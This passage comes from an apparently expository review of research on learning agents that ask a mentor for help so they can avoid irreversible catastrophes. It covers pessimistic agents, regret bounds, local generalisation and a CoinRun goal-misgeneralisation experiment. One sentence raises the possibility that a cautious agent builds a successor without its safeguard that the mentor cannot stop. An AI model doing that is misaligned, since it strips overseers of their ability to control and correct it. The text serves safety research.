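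Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring therefore falls to zero, and that, in the limit, Mentee's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position. Both results hold with probability 1, provided Mentee's horizon does not keep growing. The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, and Mentee may do better than the mentor.

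Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee covers only what the agent can achieve from its current situation, so an agent in a trap can still meet it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe. When Mentee acts for itself, it may generalise badly from what it has learned and destroy itself.

An approximate version of Mentee, an agent that sometimes defers to a mentor, was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and places that gave a reward of 1 three times in four. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred on about 6.7% of steps. None of the other agents had access to the mentor, so the test shows the value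 of having one but not whether Mentee's rule for deferring is better than a simpler rule.

### Deferring when something is new

Later work tries to protect the agent when it acts on its own. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case over a set of plausible world models and can defer to a mentor. Under an assumption about the agent's models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will never cause an event that has not happened before, with a probability that the designer can set close to 1.

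Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) produce a similar effect more simply in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, for some large L. Once it is used to rewards near 1, it sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor.

Suppose the agent gives probability q to a disaster in which every later reward is −L. Its expected value is then at most

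1 − (L + 1)q.

With L at 999, this reaches −1 when q is 0.002, so a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to make the agent hand over control. The agent also follows a mentor for periods that start at random, to learn from what the mentor does. The chance of starting one falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as the best of several mentors at almost every step, again judged from its current position. The number of exceptions grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), so a task 1,000 times longer would have about 100 times as many. They also prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor does. The required L doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognises the event, so the protection is strongest against events that are simple to describe.

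The same caution stops the agent from doing anything good that its mentors have never done. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. No computer can run the exact agent, so a real version would need an approximate predictor.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) works out when an approximation would still make the same decision to hand over control, for an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The ideal expected value must differ from the threshold by more than

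(L + 1)b + ζ,

where b limits the error in the predicted probabilities and ζ limits the error in planning. With L at 999, b at 0.001 and perfect planning, the margin is 1. A threshold of −1 would then guarantee the right decision only if the ideal value was above 0 or below −2. The larger L is, the more accurate the predictions need to be for the same margin.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

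Computing an updated belief can take too long in a complicated environment. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues study an agent that does not compute one. At each step t, the agent observes a situation x_t and either chooses an action or asks the mentor. The payoff μ_t(x_t, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step after action a, given that none has occurred so far.

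The agent's chance of surviving the whole task is the product of its payoffs, so regret is a difference between two products:

regret = Π_t μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π_t μ_t(x_t, agent's action).

Plaut and colleagues require this total, not just the average per step, to shrink to zero as the number of steps T grows. Their agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes its payoffs, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe has happened.

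#### What the agent can infer from similar situations

The agent needs some way to apply an answer to situations it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar one. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

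L is now a constant that limits how quickly the advice becomes unreliable. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, copying the mentor's earlier action changes the chance of survival by at most 0.001.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks to zero. In the worst case, the agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is certain to survive.

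The proof divides a line of possible situations into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. For example, with 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L equal to 1, the agent can only guess in the 9,000 or more sections it never asks about. It makes about 450,000 wrong choices there, each with an average risk of 0.000025, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

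The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, local generalisation would make each mistake so harmless that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 60% chance of survival.

#### A mentor whose policy the agent can learn

The construction works because the mentor's choice in each section is independent of all the others. A real mentor's choices usually follow more of a pattern. Suppose a doctor gives one treatment to patients whose temperature is above some level and another to everyone else. Each answer narrows down that level, so the agent can learn from a few answers what the doctor would do for many patients.

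The VC dimension of a set of policies is a standard measure of this kind of simplicity. It is the largest number of situations for which the set includes every combination of two actions. The doctor's set of temperature rules has a VC dimension of 1 because, with two patients, no rule gives the high-temperature treatment to the cooler one and the other treatment to the warmer one. In the construction with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as sections are added.

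Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite VC dimension. They also assume the situations are not too concentrated in any small region. If an opponent can choose every situation exactly, the set must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter requirement. Even the set of temperature rules does not meet this requirement if temperature can take any value in a range.

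Their algorithm has two parts. The first gives a weight to each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It then usually picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before the agent takes the action this policy recommends, the second part looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action. If it finds none close enough, the agent asks the mentor.

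The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If n numbers describe a situation and the task has T steps, total regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)). When n is 1, making the task 1,000 times longer cuts total regret to about a tenth and the rate of questions to about a third.

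A longer task can have a lower total risk because the agent knows the length in advance and uses a stricter standard of similarity when the task is longer. In this example, two situations have to be about 100 times closer in the longer task to count as similar.

### From survival to reward

An agent can survive while achieving very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues, extends the approach to reward in MDPs with irreversible actions and possibly infinitely many states. It defines regret as the difference between the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point and the reward the agent collects. If the mentor would have gone to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret grows with every step. This comparison is stricter than Mentee's, which starts from the agent's current position.

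The proof turns a standard learner into a safe one in three steps, each of which reduces a harder problem to an easier one.

A learner that expects to hear the right answer at every step can be modified to ask only k times on average in T steps. The modified learner ignores the steps on which it does not ask, which multiplies the limit on its mistakes by about T/k. If the original learner makes at most five mistakes, a version that asks on a tenth of the steps makes at most 50 on average.

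Second, they add the check for similar situations. If the agent acts on its own only within a distance ε of an earlier answer with the same action, each mistake adds at most L · ε to the danger. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, 50 mistakes add at most 0.05.

The third step does not change the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues show that if the total danger added is at most r, the regret in reward is at most

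(T + 1) · r.

As r shrinks to zero, this grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step also shrinks to zero. The guarantee in the second step has to hold for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including one in which a missed opportunity is the catastrophe. An agent that always stays home avoids the pit but earns little, so it fails under that payoff function. An agent that meets the guarantee must stay close to the mentor in every way that could matter. Local generalisation now applies to the dynamics as well, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state gives similar chances of reaching each next state.

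#### The cost of more dimensions

Over T steps, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The average regret and the average number of questions per step therefore shrink to zero, but very slowly when n is large.

| Dimensions | How much longer the task must be to cut the limit on average regret tenfold |
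|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 1 million times |
| 5 | 1 trillion times |
| 10 | 10²² times |

The agent needs answers spread throughout the space of states. Spacing them 0.1 apart takes 10 answers along a line of length 1, but 10 billion in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, although it assumes that every mistake is recoverable. The slow rate therefore seems to come more from the number of dimensions than from the risk of irrecoverable mistakes. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask about every region.

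### What the methods assume

The methods differ in what the agent has to know before it starts and in what it can expect to achieve.

| | Kosoy | Mentee | Plaut and colleagues, reward version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Finite number of states | Any environment with computable probabilities | Possibly infinitely many states, with a measure of distance |
| What the agent knows at the start | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | Prior beliefs that include the true environment and the mentor's policy | A learnable set of policies that includes the mentor's |
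| When it asks | When an action might be unsafe | More often when it expects to learn more | When a state is unfamiliar, and at random |
| What the mentor must do | Never enter a trap, and sometimes act optimally | Explore safely, though the reward guarantee does not require it | Follow a fixed policy that works in similar states |
| Reward achieved | Close to the best possible | At least the mentor's, from the agent's current position | Close to the mentor's, from the start |
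| Speed of learning | Known | Unknown | Known, but slow in many dimensions |

Kosoy's agent has the strongest guarantee on reward, but someone must list the possible models and describe how the mentor would act under each. Plaut and colleagues replace that list with a judgement about which states are alike. This is more realistic if the agent never sees exactly the same state twice, but a mistaken judgement can be fatal.

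### A mentor who can help in time

None of these methods works if the mentor knows no more than the agent. Ground control could have been the mentor on the last flight of X-15-3, but it told the pilot that all was well while the aircraft drifted off its heading. The mentor must also answer before the agent is committed. A driver who takes over from a car that is already skidding may know how to drive safely but have no safe action left. Ebtekar and Cohen raise a related concern, that each mentor inherits the results of someone else's actions.

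If no mentor is available, the agent may have the option of not acting. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that already has a policy suited to familiar situations. In each round it either follows the policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward for following it is positive in the most familiar situation. Like the strength of the ice in the SafeMDP example, this reward changes only gradually with distance, so the agent can safely follow the policy in situations close to the most familiar one.

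Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can have infinite expected regret. This happens when very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance from familiar ones infinite. If every situation is very unfamiliar, and more unfamiliar in longer tasks, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that average regret shrinks to zero, because the agent has nowhere safe to learn. Their cautious algorithm does achieve this when situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, but it needs far more experience as the number of dimensions grows.

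Abstaining is a good substitute for a mentor only when doing nothing is safe. For example, a program that reads X-rays can leave a difficult image for later, but an autopilot has to keep flying the aircraft.

### Noticing that something is new

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly. They compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The right distance measure is not always obvious. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. But if the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, a measure based only on size would wrongly place the two close together.

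*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent can notice when it needs help. The agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, it could be anywhere, and an agent without help tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. The agent could get help from a mentor, a second agent trained with the coin in different places.

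The researchers tried five rules that made the agent ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. All five improved its results, but the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. They also tried a program that looks for unusual images, applied either to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. The program worked better than the five rules, but no better overall than asking at random times. Asking at random times also clearly beat the five rules, perhaps because more of the questions came early enough to help.

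Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a program on the test version of the game. It learned to ask for help when the coin was in view and did much better than all the other methods, but an agent in a new environment could not have had that training. The researchers suspect that the original agent's internal representation did not include the coin, since the agent had never needed to look for one. If so, no rule based on that representation could have detected that the coin had moved.

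The experiment covered only one game and one training method, and an agent that misses a coin loses only a reward of 10. Even so, the experiment tests the ability that these guarantees assume, and the agent mostly failed. If an agent asks a mentor only after making a mistake, the mentor gives it little protection from permanent mistakes.

### The quality of the mentor

A guarantee that an agent will do as well as its mentor offers little protection if the mentor is unreliable. A mentor with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. An agent that did exactly as well would have no regret relative to the mentor, but it would almost certainly be destroyed within those 10,000 steps.

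Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor, but it depends even more on the mentor never making a fatal mistake. Under all its hypotheses, the mentor takes only safe actions, so the agent treats anything it sees the mentor do as safe in that state. Suppose the mentor is a surgeon who makes a dangerous cut by mistake, and the patient happens to survive. The agent would conclude that the cut was safe and might repeat it on other patients.

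Plaut and colleagues argue that anyone using an agent where the stakes are high should make sure it has a mentor who is almost always safe. If a task has no such mentor, they suggest that it may be better not to use the agent for it.
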